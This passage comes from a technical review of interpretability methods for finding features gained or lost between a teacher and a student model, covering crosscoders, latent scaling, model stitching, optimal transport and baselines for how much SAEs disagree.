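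Features in superposition overlap slightly, so $\beta_j^B$ is seldom exactly zero even for a latent that really is exclusive. To allow for this, Minder and colleagues compute $\beta_j^A$ in the same way from the teacher's activations and take the ratio

$$\nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^B}{\beta_j^A}.$$

A ratio near 0 suggests that only the teacher has the latent's direction on these tokens, and a ratio near 1 suggests that both networks have it equally. For a student-only latent, the teacher and student swap roles.

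A high ratio shows that a latent is not exclusive, but not whether complete shrinkage or latent decoupling made it look exclusive. Shrinkage leaves the concept in the student's reconstruction error and decoupling puts it in the reconstruction, so Minder and colleagues repeat the fit on each part separately:

| Ratio | What the latent has to explain | A high value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Error ratio, $\nu^\varepsilon$ | each network's activation minus the contributions of all other latents | complete shrinkage |
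| Reconstruction ratio, $\nu^r$ | each network's reconstruction from all latents | latent decoupling |

They call a chat-only latent truly chat-specific if its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5 and its error ratio is below 0.2. Dumas and colleagues instead use a single cut-off of 0.3 on $\nu$. These cut-offs are conventions, so it is useful to compare a chat-only latent's ratios with those of shared latents. A ratio of 0.4 suggests a real difference if shared latents mostly score near 1, but not if they also score 0.4.

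### What a middling ratio can mean

The refusal example shows why a single cut-off can mislead. Suppose a teacher-only latent writes $c+c_1$, the general refusal component plus the component for dangerous requests, while the student has only $c$. On the tokens where the latent fires, it matches the teacher's activation exactly, so $\beta^A = 1$. In the student, the dot product of $c+c_1$ with $c$ is 1 and the squared length of $c+c_1$ is 2, so $\beta^B = 0.5$ and the ratio is 0.5. These values were calculated by hand rather than measured on a trained crosscoder.

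More generally, if the finer component has strength $t$, the ratio is $1/(1+t^2)$:

| Strength of the finer component, $t$ | $\nu$ |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.04 |

In all four cases, the networks share a concept and the teacher adds a distinction. With a cut-off at 0.5, the first case would count as a false difference and the last two as real ones. Both labels are wrong because the student has the concept but lacks the distinction. If another latent reconstructs $c$ in the student, the whole effect appears in the reconstruction ratio and looks like latent decoupling.

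A ratio of 0.5 has other possible causes. The student may have the same concept at half strength, or at full strength on only half of the latent's tokens. The second case is easy to recognise because the student's activation along the latent's direction is either full or absent on each token. To separate half strength from an added distinction, a researcher could average the student's activations over the latent's tokens and subtract the average over similar tokens where the latent is inactive. In the ideal case, the resulting vector has a cosine of 1 with the latent's direction if the student has the same concept at half strength, and 0.71 if it has only $c$.

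Latent scaling also assumes that both networks use the same directions. This is reasonable for a model and its fine-tuned version. For two separately trained networks of equal width, the formula still gives a value, but it could be near zero for every latent, including shared ones. For networks of different widths, the dot product is undefined.

### The Gemma 2 2B study

Minder and colleagues tested the method on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They trained one L1 crosscoder and one BatchTopK crosscoder on activations from layer 13 of 26, using 100 million tokens each of web text and chat logs. Both had 73,728 latents and a target L0 of 100 (about 100 active latents per token). They then fitted the ratios on 50 million tokens.

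| | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only latents with a ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 (67%) | 1 (0.7%) |

The L1 crosscoder had over twenty times as many chat-only latents by decoder norm as the BatchTopK crosscoder, but two-thirds of the L1 ones were false by this test. The reconstruction ratios of the L1 chat-only latents overlapped heavily with those of shared latents, which suggests decoupling, and their error ratios reached about 0.5, which suggests shrinkage. The BatchTopK chat-only latents showed almost no sign of either problem.

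A comparison of 3,176 latents with 134 is lopsided, so the researchers also took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative decoder norms and counted how many in each set had both ratios below a threshold. BatchTopK had more at every threshold. They also tabulate the following counts:

| Both ratios below | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13 | 301 |
| 0.4 | 201 | 979 |
| 0.6 | 982 | 2,035 |
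| 0.8 | 2,970 | 3,269 |

The last BatchTopK figure exceeds 3,176, so this column must include latents from outside the matched set. In the first row, at most 134 of the 301 BatchTopK latents can have passed the norm cut-off for chat-only latents, so at least 167 did not. With BatchTopK, a norm cut-off of 0.9 seldom flags a latent falsely, but it misses more than half of the latents that strict latent scaling would accept.

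Relative decoder norm works better as a ranking. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, it correlated at 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. (The paper reports both correlations as positive, though a higher norm score should go with a lower ratio.) In the L1 crosscoder, the latents with the lowest error ratios often did not have the highest norm scores.

The L1 problem recurred in four more pairs of models:

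| Pair | L1: exclusive to the later model | False | BatchTopK: exclusive to the later model | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B, before and after reinforcement learning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

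BatchTopK flagged no latents in the last two rows, so the zeros there don't measure its accuracy. In the medical pair, 13 BatchTopK latents had both ratios below 0.2, so the norm cut-off probably missed some real changes. After narrow training of this kind, which is similar in scale to many distillation runs, finding no gained features is weak evidence that a student gained none.

The researchers also checked the crosscoder from the earlier open-source replication on Gemma. Only 17.7% of its chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios within the central 95% of the shared latents' range, but its error ratios were even higher than in their own L1 crosscoder. Shrinkage seems to have been the larger problem in that crosscoder.

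Latents that pass the test also tend to be easier to interpret. One BatchTopK latent fired on false statements by the user, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, and another on questions about the model's own feelings. Among the L1 chat-only latents, those with the highest ratios were the hardest to interpret. But 40% of the BatchTopK chat-only latents fired mainly on the formatting tokens that separate the user's turns from the model's, so some apparently new concepts may depend on the chat format.

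Nearly all of this evidence concerns gained features. Minder and colleagues did not study base-only latents closely, and they looked only at the middle layers of small models, so there is less reason to trust a "lost" latent that passes the test than a gained one.

Latent scaling doesn't need a crosscoder. Dumas and colleagues trained an SAE on the chat model alone, applied latent scaling to its latents, and found more chat-specific ones than with the crosscoder. When they trained the SAE on the base model instead, they got "chat-specific" latents that they could not interpret. The SAE approach can also easily miss cases where the chat model reuses an old concept in a new context, because the SAE has one latent for both uses.

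### Patching latents into the other model

A latent can be exclusive and still make no difference to what a model does. To test for an effect on behavior, Minder and colleagues took the base model's activation at layer 13, added the contributions of a chosen set $S$ of latents,

$$h_S(x) = h^{base}(x) + \sum_{j\in S} f_j(x)\,d_j^{chat},$$

and ran the result through the rest of the chat model, as in the test of the difference SAE. They measured the gap to the chat model's own next-token predictions by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If a set of latents carries much of the difference between the models, adding it should reduce the divergence a lot.

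They ran this test on 512 conversations with responses by the chat model. Without added latents, the divergence over the first nine response tokens they measured was more than three times the divergence over whole responses, so the early tokens give the clearest signal. Replacing all the latents reduced the divergence by 78% on early tokens and by 59% over whole responses, with almost no difference between the two crosscoders.

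The crosscoders differed in which latents held that information. For BatchTopK, the researchers ranked the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms and patched in each half separately. The top half reduced the early divergence by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with the higher norms did no better than the other half, and sometimes worse. When the researchers ranked the L1 latents by latent scaling instead, the better-ranked half nearly matched the BatchTopK result.

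This is good evidence for the ranking, but not for the usual cut-off. The top half contains 1,588 latents, and at most 134 of them count as chat-only. The other 1,454 or more have substantial decoder vectors in both models, so exclusive latents alone cannot account for the 50%. Dumas and colleagues also ran their test with an explicit limit on $\nu$. Crosscoder latents with $\nu$ below 0.3 or 0.6 closed only about 10–20% of the gap, while their smallest difference SAE closed 37% with latents below 0.3 and 55% with latents below 0.6.

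As the comparison with the difference SAE showed, much of what affects behavior lies outside the crosscoder's dictionary. This is less true of the early tokens, where patching in the chat model's reconstruction error did less than half as well as patching in its reconstruction. Over whole responses, patching in the error did slightly better than patching in the reconstruction. Even a complete list of exclusive latents would omit whatever the error contains, so a student could have gained a feature that no latent represents.

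Using the chat model's full activations on formatting tokens, and the base model's everywhere else, worked as well as using the more chat-specific half of the latents, or slightly better.

Minder and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation, which is that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that chat-tuning created from an old concept that now fires in different places. Latent scaling and patching cannot distinguish them either. If the base model has a concept but never uses it on the tokens where the chat-only latent fires, $\beta^{base}$ is zero and the latent appears chat-specific. Patching in the latent also changes behavior, because using an old concept in a new place is a real change in what the model does.

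### Why different networks need a map

A researcher can't add a direction from the teacher to the activations of a student with a different width. Even when the widths match, separately trained networks may use different directions for the same concept. Comparing effects on behavior therefore requires a translation between the two models' activation spaces.

In model stitching, a researcher runs the same text through both networks and fits a linear map that predicts one network's activations from the other's. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) used such maps to transfer steering vectors for the response language between Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Whole SAEs did not transfer between models without additional training.

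If the two models use different tokenizers, the researcher first has to decide which activations to pair. For their crosscoders, Jiralerspong and Bricken match stretches of text and use the activation on the last token of each. If one model reads "1989" as a single token and the other as "198" and "9", they pair the activation on "1989" with the one on "9". This worked for more than 99% of 1,000 sample texts in both of their model pairs. The models in one pair also had different widths, 4,096 and 2,880.

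### The exclusivity score

Jiralerspong and Bricken used stitching to score how exclusive a latent is. They fit the maps between the two models separately from the crosscoder, so that a flaw in its alignment doesn't carry over into the score. The procedure for each latent is as follows:

1. Translate the latent's decoder vector into the other model's space.
2. Steer the first model with the original vector and the second with the translated one, at ten strengths and on three open prompts such as "What's on your mind?"
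3. Have Claude 4.1 Opus rate how similar the two models' changes in behavior are, from 1 (completely different) to 5 (nearly identical), ignoring any loss of coherence.
4. Subtract the rating from 6, so that 5 means highly exclusive and 1 means shared.

They checked 25 of the ratings by hand. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, they sampled 500 latents of each kind (shared, Llama-only and Qwen-only) from both a standard crosscoder and a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which reserves part of its dictionary for each model. From the standard crosscoder, they took the 500 latents with the most extreme relative norms for each model. They kept only latents that were active, interpretable and clearly effective for steering.

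The exclusive latents of the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder mostly scored near 5. Those of the standard crosscoder fell into two groups, with many near 1, meaning their effects transferred almost perfectly. Shared latents scored much the same in both designs. Jiralerspong and Bricken call this "some evidence" that reserved latents are more exclusive, which seems about right. The results also show that an extreme norm in a standard crosscoder does not reliably indicate that a latent is exclusive to one of two separately developed models.

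A high score for a single latent is harder to interpret. In one published example, amplifying a Llama latent for floating islands made Llama describe itself as a floating island resort, while Qwen, steered with the translated vector, repeated phrases about "the user". The latent got the maximum exclusivity score of 5. Qwen can presumably represent islands, so the map probably translated this direction badly. A map fitted to minimise average error can be inaccurate on rare subjects because they contribute little to that average. A score of 5 therefore shows only that the map found no direction in the other model with a similar effect, and the other model may still have the concept.

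The published formula may add to the problem because it translates a decoder vector $d$ into $Wd+b$, where $b$ is the map's constant term. A direction is a difference between two activations, so the constant cancels and the translation should be $Wd$ alone. If the code follows the formula, every translated vector includes the same extra $b$, which would make latents look more exclusive than they are.

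The limitations they list include the choice of prompts, the judge's ability to notice subtle effects, the quality of the map, and the loss of latents whose steering effects are real but hard to see. Scoring shared latents with the same map would help check its quality, because a high score for a latent that both networks clearly have would reveal a bad translation.

In the refusal example, the result depends on which latent the researcher translates. The student's activation is $c$ whenever the teacher's is $c+c_1$, so an accurate map sends the teacher-only latent for $c+c_1$ to $c$. Steering would make the teacher refuse as if a request were dangerous and the student refuse in general, so a judge would probably give a middling score. If the teacher-only latent writes just $c_1$, and the text also contains plain refusals, the map sends it to zero. Steering then has no effect on the student,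 and the latent correctly scores as exclusive.

### Looking for relatives

The third check is to search the dictionary for other latents that encode the same concept. In a crosscoder trained on a model and its fine-tuned version, a researcher can compare an exclusive latent's decoder vector with every vector in the other model's decoder. Minder and colleagues found their 109 pairs of near-identical exclusive latents this way. The paper's main text gives the pairs' cosine similarity as 1, but the appendix sets the threshold at 0.9. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only latent had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with any latent whose relative norm was below 0.6.

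The search has to include shared latents, as the blue and green experiment showed. Its results also depend on the cut-off for decoder cosine. Delisle and Tan count latents from different training runs as the same when their cosine exceeds 0.7. In the refusal example, the teacher-only vector $c+c_1$ and the student's $c$ have a cosine of 0.71, so they would count as relatives at 0.7 but not at 0.9. A search at 0.9 finds duplicates but misses cases where one network has added a distinction to a concept.

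Similar vectors can belong to latents that fire together or to latents that never do. To tell these apart, Minder and colleagues define an activation divergence. They take the highest activation that either latent reaches, call a firing high if it exceeds 70% of that maximum, and compute

$$\text{divergence} = \frac{\text{tokens where one latent is high and the other is below 30\%}}{\text{tokens where at least one latent is high}}.$$

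A score of 0 means that the two latents always fire strongly together, which suggests that they are copies of one concept. A score of 1 means that they never do, which suggests that the same direction is used in two different ways. However, the score can be misleading because it measures both latents against a common maximum. If one latent always fires exactly a quarter as strongly as the other, it never reaches 30% of that maximum, so the divergence is 1 even though the two fire on the same tokens. Activation similarity would also be 1, which would reveal the error.

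Even if the teacher and student have different widths, a researcher can compare latents' firing patterns across the two networks and their decoder vectors within one network. If a teacher-only latent's decoder vector is close to the teacher's vector for a shared latent, the teacher-only latent may represent a narrower version of a concept that the student also has.

Searching the other network for a single latent similar to the model-exclusive one fails when that network spreads the concept over several latents, for example evenly across four. Finding such splits requires matching groups of latents.

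The table applies each check to a teacher-only latent in four idealised cases, which show that the checks complement each other. The cases assume that the two networks have equal width and use the same directions, and that a map fits their paired activations perfectly. The values are again calculated by hand. In the last case, the student has a general refusal latent and the teacher's two kinds of refusal are equally common.

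| True situation | $\nu$ | Effect of the translated vector on the student | Cosine with closest student vector | Divergence from that latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student lacks the concept | 0 | none | low | – |
| Both have it on the same tokens | 1 | same as in the teacher | 1 | 0 |
| Both have it, but never on the same tokens | 0 | none | 1 | 1 |
| Teacher adds a distinction to a shared concept | 0.5 | general refusal | 0.71 | 0.5 |

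In the third case, both stitching and latent scaling fail. Stitching fails because the map is trained on paired activations, and no pair contains the concept in both networks. Only the decoder cosine can distinguish this case from one where the student lacks the concept, and that cosine is undefined when the teacher and student have different widths.

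## Matching groups of latents and measuring the baseline

When a teacher and a student each have their own SAE, the latents of the two SAEs have no built-in correspondence. A group of latents in one may correspond to a single latent in the other, which one-to-one pairing cannot represent. Looser matching methods can, but researchers who use them still need a baseline, because two SAEs trained on the same network also differ, sometimes in most of their latents. Until researchers measure that difference, they can't tell how much of the difference between teacher and student comes from the models themselves.

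### Letting latents share a partner

The simplest change is to let several latents have the same partner. In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) tried this on Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, using existing SAEs for several layers of each model. For one-to-one matching, they repeatedly paired the two unmatched latents, one from each dictionary, whose firing strengths were most correlated, until one dictionary had no unmatched latents left. For many-to-one matching, they gave each latent in the smaller dictionary its most correlated partner in the larger one, even if another latent already had that partner.

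The result of many-to-one matching depends on its direction. In the even four-way split, the teacher has one latent for mathematics and the student has four. Matching from student to teacher gives all four student latents the right partner, but matching from teacher to student pairs the teacher's latent with only one of them, so the other three look new. A researcher therefore needs to match in both directions.

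Many-to-one matching also finds a match for every latent, however poor, so the researcher needs to set a threshold to detect any gains or losses. A threshold of 0.7 would reject all four correct pairs in the split.

Son and colleagues scored the matched lists with SVCCA, which measures how well two sets of vectors cover the same directions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best pair of layers scored 0.73 with one-to-one matching and 0.69 with many-to-one matching. Random pairs mostly scored below 0.02. When four latents share a partner, that partner's vector enters the comparison four times, so the matched list covers fewer directions. This probably lowers the score by itself, so the lower many-to-one score doesn't show that splitting is rare.

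The study also shows that how well two layers match can depend heavily on the measure. The last layer studied in the larger model matched the smaller model poorly by SVCCA, with an average score of 0.37. Yet that same layer and layer 22 of the smaller model had the best match (0.70) when measured by the correlation of firing strengths.

### Matching a concept to a set of latents

If people have already labelled where a concept occurs, a researcher can look for a set of latents that covers it. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, did this for image models, with photographs of birds labelled by attribute and everyday scenes labelled by the objects in them. Their procedure builds the set one latent at a time:

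1. Treat each latent as simply on or off for each image.
2. Choose the latent that agrees best with the label.
3. Set aside the labelled images that this latent covers, and choose the latent that agrees best with the label on those that remain.
4. Count the concept as present wherever any chosen latent fires. Stop when another latent no longer raises the F1 score, or when the set reaches its maximum size, which was three in the main experiments.

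In the four-way split, with all four kinds of mathematics equally common, a single student latent is always right when it fires but fires on only a quarter of the cases, so its F1 score is 0.40. Three of the latents together cover three quarters of the cases and score 0.86, and all four together score 1.

The result also depends on how the procedure measures agreement in steps 2 and 3. Suppose the dictionary has a broad latent for technical writing, which fires on all the mathematics and on an equal amount of other text. Its F1 score is 0.67, so a procedure that chooses by F1 picks it first. The search then stops because this latent covers all the mathematics. Klotz and colleagues also tried $F_{0.5}$, which gives more weight to precision than to recall. The broad latent has an $F_{0.5}$ of 0.56 and each narrow one has 0.63, so the procedure chooses three narrow latents and ends with an F1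 of 0.86. In the experiments, $F_{0.5}$ tended to give the best sets.

Klotz and colleagues found that sets of up to three latents scored higher than the best single latent on both image collections and with all four SAE designs they tested. Part of this advantage is automatic. If the procedure chooses by F1, it starts from the best single latent and adds others only when they raise the score, so the set cannot score lower. Larger dictionaries are also more likely to produce a match by chance. To correct for both effects, they subtracted the score that an untrained SAE gets under the same procedure, and the advantage remained. This is reasonable evidence that the SAEs had spread some concepts over several latents.

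The procedure handles splits but not combinations. Klotz and colleagues motivate it with the example of a striped belly, which an SAE might represent with one latent for stripes and another for the belly. Recognising a striped belly requires both latents to fire, but the procedure accepts an image if either one does.

A group of latents may also match the labels because it tracks something that often appears with the concept, rather than the concept itself. To check for this, Klotz and colleagues edited images to change a single attribute, such as a bird's breast from plain to spotted, and looked at whether the matched latents switched on or off. For TopK SAEs on the bird photographs, larger dictionaries matched the labels better up to 2,048 latents, but the response to the edits peaked at a smaller dictionary size and then fell sharply. Having more candidate latents can therefore produce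 a group that matches the labels better but represents the concept less well.

The same approach could compare a teacher with a student, though none of these experiments did so. A researcher would label one collection of texts, find a set of latents for each concept in each dictionary, and compare the scores. The latents don't have to match each other, so the widths of the networks don't matter. However, the method can only test concepts that someone has thought to label. A low score may also result from the student's SAE rather than the student itself. Klotz and colleagues' SAEs all scored well below linear probes trained on the same activations, so the image models contained information about the attributes that no small set of latents captured.

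### Optimal transport, step by step

Optimal transport needs no labels. It treats the latents of each dictionary as piles of sand and finds the way to turn one set of piles into the other with the least total movement. Because a pile can be split among several places, one latent can correspond to several others. Suvorikova and colleagues set up the problem as follows for dictionaries A and B.

**Weights.** After scaling every decoder vector to length 1, give each latent a mass equal to its average squared activation, and divide by the dictionary's total:

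$$a_j = \frac{E[h_j^2]}{\sum_\ell E[h_\ell^2]}.$$

The masses $b_k$ of dictionary B follow in the same way, so each dictionary has a total mass of 1.

**Costs.** Moving one unit of mass from latent $j$ to latent $k$ costs

$$c_{jk} = 2\big(1-\rho(j,k)\big),$$

where $\rho$ is the activation similarity. The cost is 0 if the two latents always fire together in the same proportion and 2 if they never fire together.

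A plan is a table whose entries $P_{jk}\ge 0$ give the mass sent from latent $j$ to latent $k$. Row $j$ must sum to $a_j$, the mass of latent $j$, and column $k$ must sum to $b_k$, the mass of latent $k$. The optimal plan has the lowest total cost $\sum_{jk} c_{jk}P_{jk}$.

A fraction $P_{jk}/a_j$ of latent $j$'s mass goes to latent $k$, where it makes up a fraction $P_{jk}/b_k$ of latent $k$'s mass.

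If we include only the five latents in the even four-way split, the teacher's latent has a mass of 1 and each of the student's four has a mass of 0.25. The column totals allow only one plan, which sends a quarter of the teacher's mass to each student latent. All the mass on both sides is matched, so the plan shows nothing lost or gained.

This plan still has a cost of 1 per unit of mass, half the maximum, because the similarity is 0.5. An even sixteen-way split would have a cost of 1.5. Anyone who reports only the total cost, or counts only the mass that goes to partners with a similarity above 0.7, will treat a split as a difference. A simple remedy is to add up the firing strengths of the four student latents. In this example the sum equals the teacher's latent on every token, so the two have a similarity of 1.

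Absorption needs a slightly larger table. Suppose the student's general latent fails to fire on 20% of its squared activation, where a merged latent has taken over. If the general and specific features are equally strong whenever they occur together, the masses before normalisation and the cheapest plan are:

| | Student's general latent | Student's merged latent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's general latent | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
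| Teacher's specific latent | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

The teacher's general latent sends 80% of its mass to its counterpart and 20% to the merged latent, the same shares that the student kept and absorbed. The totals would also allow some of the specific latent's mass to go to the student's general latent, with the teacher's general latent sending more to the merged one. But the specific latent and the student's general latent never fire together, so such a plan would not be optimal. Half of the mass in the merged column comes from each of the teacher's latents, which shows that the merged latent combines two features.

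One-to-one and nearest-neighbour matching both fail at 60% absorption, while the transport plan assigns 40% of the mass to the counterpart and 60% to the merged latent.

### What a transport plan cannot show

These examples are simple because they leave out the rest of the dictionary. In a full dictionary, all latents share the same total mass, and the row and column totals can force bad matches. Suppose mathematics makes up 4% of the teacher's total mass but only 3% of the student's, because other features are stronger in the student. At least a quarter of the teacher's mathematics mass must then be matched to unrelated latents, even if the student has the whole concept.

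For the same reason, the plan always assigns each feature to some latent. If the student lacks a feature, its mass goes to an unrelated latent at a transport cost near 2. This raises the total cost, but a feature that splits into many parts can have a similar effect. Suvorikova and colleagues also analyse a version that penalises departures from the row and column totals instead of forbidding them. That version could leave mass unmatched, which would suit gained and lost features better, but their main experiments use the strict version.

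One pair of latents from those experiments shows how to read the two kinds of fraction. The experiments used five SAEs with 64 latents each, trained on TinyStories-1M, a very small language model trained on children's stories. The SAEs differed only in their random seed. A latent in one SAE and a latent in another both fired most on "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, 98.75% of the first latent's mass went to the second, but that mass made up only 54.76% of the second latent's total.

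The second latent therefore had about 1.8 times the mass of the first, and 45% of its mass came from other latents. The second latent represents almost everything the first does, but also something else. One-to-one matching would have treated them as the same feature and hidden this difference. The asymmetry does not prove that the second latent has a broader meaning, because a latent can also have more mass by firing more strongly. It also does not reflect a difference between networks, since both SAEs describe the same one. If the pair had come from a teacher and a student, a reader could have mistaken the asymmetry for evidence that distillation had narrowed or broadened a concept.

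The fractions also depend on the texts. Suvorikova and colleagues compared 120 fractions between stories about families and stories about animals, and found that 91 differed after correcting for the number of tests. Rare features are a particular problem. If a latent fires strongly in only one document in a thousand, a sample of 768 documents, the number the study used for each topic, has a 46% chance of containing no such document. The estimated fraction could then be wrong without the error being reflected in the usual confidence interval.

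Suvorikova and colleagues smooth the plan by adding a penalty, with adjustable strength $\varepsilon$, that pulls it towards spreading each latent's mass over all partners in proportion to their size. This makes the plan unique and easier to compute but also creates apparent splits. The middle column below shows the share of mass that stays in place when they compare an SAE with itself, which should be 100%. The last column shows the effective number of partners per latent when they compare two seeds.

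| $\varepsilon$ | Mass that stays in place, same SAE | Effective partners, different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 100% | 2.7 |
| 0.10 | 99.8% | 5.7 |
| 0.20 | 93% | 14.3 |
| 0.30 | 69% | 24.0 |
| 0.60 | 21% | 39.3 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.30$, an average latent seems to correspond to 24 of the other dictionary's 64 latents, but most of that spread comes from the smoothing. A researcher looking for splits should use a small $\varepsilon$ and first check that the method can match a dictionary to itself.

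Suvorikova and colleagues stress that even a clean plan does not directly show what latents mean, because it is based on when they fire. They construct a case of absorption in which the general and specific features push the model's output in opposite directions. If the costs in this case measure effects on the output instead of firing patterns, the optimal plan sends the specific latent's mass to the remaining general latent rather than the merged one.

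All of their comparisons use two SAEs trained at the same location in the same model, so applying the method to a teacher and a student is an extrapolation. The method can still be computed, because activation similarity works across networks and the masses are calculated separately for each dictionary. But the masses then depend on how strongly each network represents everything else, as in the 4% and 3% example, and no experiment has shown how much this distorts the plan.

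### How much SAEs of the same network disagree

Two SAEs trained on the same network should show no gained or lost features. The number of such features that a matching method reports for them is its baseline, and a comparison of two networks is evidence of a difference only if its count exceeds that baseline.

The baseline mismatch can be high. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found substantially different latents in SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, cite an overlap as low as 30% for standard SAEs. At that overlap, a researcher who mistook the two dictionaries for those of a teacher and a student would report 70% of the teacher's features as lost.

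Song and colleagues argue that better training can avoid much of this. They trained SAEs with about 16,000 latents on Pythia-160M and measured consistency by pairing the latents of two runs one to one and averaging the cosines between the paired decoder vectors. TopK SAEs reached about 0.80. This is probably near the best case, because they chose the settings that gave the highest consistency for each SAE design.

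An average of 0.80 still leaves many latents without a close partner. In one comparison of two runs, 2,743 of 16,383 pairs (17%) had a cosine below 0.58. A threshold of 0.58 would therefore make the same network appear to have lost 2,743 features and gained as many. The latents in these pairs also differed in meaning. When a language model rated the similarity of paired latents' explanations from 1 to 10, pairs above 0.58 averaged 8.3 and pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1.

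Rare latents were the least consistent:

| Firings per million tokens | Latents | Mean cosine between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700–592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Suvorikova and colleagues found a similar pattern with transport costs in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and a larger TinyStories model. The latents holding the top 50% of the mass accounted for 16–29% of the cost of matching two seeds, while those holding the bottom 10% accounted for 28–40%. A single baseline for the whole dictionary is therefore too strict for common features and too lenient for rare ones. This matters for distillation if the features a student fails to learn are mostly rare.

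The baseline also depends on the similarity measure. For the five small TinyStories SAEs, only 1.1% of latents had a partner in another run with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, while 29–31% had one with an activation similarity of at least 0.7. These SAEs are an extreme case, with only 64 latents each, but the gap shows that a researcher can't borrow a baseline from a study that used a different measure.

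### Different amounts of training data

Random seeds are not the only source of disagreement. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. They matched encoder vectors and decoder vectors separately, one to one. A latent had a consistent counterpart if both matchings chose the same partner, and a strict match if both cosines also exceeded 0.7. For Gemma 2 2B they report:

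| Training tokens | BatchTopK: consistent counterpart | BatchTopK: strict match | ReLU: consistent counterpart | ReLU: strict match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Even with 50 million training tokens, 71% of the BatchTopK latents had no strict match in the reference SAE. Yet the SAEs trained on 25 and 50 million tokens were generally very close to the reference in reconstruction quality. A teacher's SAE and a student's SAE can therefore both reconstruct their networks well and still be far from comparable, especially if one had less training data.

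The looser criterion gives much better figures, but it is too weak to show that two latents represent the same feature. In one example, both matchings paired a latent for medical topics with one for mathematical expressions and code, with an average cosine between 0.4 and 0.6. In a pair with an average above 0.8, both latents fired on comparative adjectives and adverbs.

The study may understate the disagreement between fully independent runs. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same position in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely by chance, so the SAEs probably started from the same random weights. On the other hand, training length may have varied along with the amount of data. Ghosh and colleagues report a fixed number of training steps, but also that each activation was used only once. At their batch size of 2,048,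 a single pass through 5 million activations would take only about 2,400 steps, compared with about 244,000 for the full set, so shorter training could explain part of the gap.

It is also unclear which SAE design gives the lowest baseline. ReLU SAEs did better than BatchTopK in this study, while Song and colleagues found TopK and BatchTopK the most consistent. The two studies varied different things and used different measures. Some of the ReLU SAEs of Ghosh and colleagues were also less sparse, with around 900 to 1,300 active latents per token, compared with 80 or 160 for BatchTopK. Song and colleagues found that BatchTopK's consistency started low and rose quickly with training, which may explain its poor results with little data.

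Training SAEs on more data does not guarantee that they will learn the same latents. Ghosh and colleagues prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same latents if, among other conditions, all the best solutions to the training problem contain the same latents. Feature splitting puts that condition in doubt, since an SAE may be able to divide a concept in several equally good ways.

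### Setting a baseline for teacher and student

None of these experiments measured a baseline for a teacher and a student, so the requirements here are inferred from them. The baseline has to use the same dictionary size, sparsity, amount of training data, texts, similarity measure and threshold as the teacher-student comparison. It also has to cover both networks, because SAEs trained on one may differ from each other more than SAEs trained on the other.

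Song and colleagues' experiments on artificial data show why. With 160 latents for 80 true features, each SAE recovered the features well (average cosine of 0.95 to the true directions), but agreement between runs was only 0.77 because the spare latents allowed several acceptable ways to represent a feature. With 80 latents for 800 features, recovery fell to 0.75 and agreement to 0.60. If a teacher represents more features than its student, dictionaries of equal size could leave the teacher closer to having too few latents and the student closer to having spare ones.

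Suppose 30% of latents are unmatched between two SAEs of the teacher, 35% between two SAEs of the student, and 40% between a teacher SAE and a student SAE. Most of the 40% is baseline. The remaining 5–10 percentage points suggest some real difference between the models, but we can't tell from them which latents are responsible.

A researcher needs repeated SAE training runs to claim that a particular feature is lost. Suppose both networks represent a concept, and each SAE has a 70% chance of learning it as a recognisable latent. If runs are independent, comparing one SAE per network will show the concept as lost with a probability of $0.7\times0.3 = 21\%$, and as gained with the same probability. If the researcher trains three SAEs on the student and calls the concept lost only when all three lack it, the probability of a false loss falls to $0.7\times0.3^3 = 1.9\%$. For a rarer concept that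 each SAE has only a 30% chance of learning, this probability falls less, from 21% to 10%, so rare features need more runs.

Crosscoders have a lower baseline in one respect, because they have no separate dictionaries that could differ. Kassem and colleagues found no difference when they compared a model with an identical copy. But their test does not cover variation between training runs, which changed the number of China-related topics that Jiralerspong and Bricken found exclusive to Qwen. A crosscoder study therefore also needs repeated runs to check which exclusive latents reappear.

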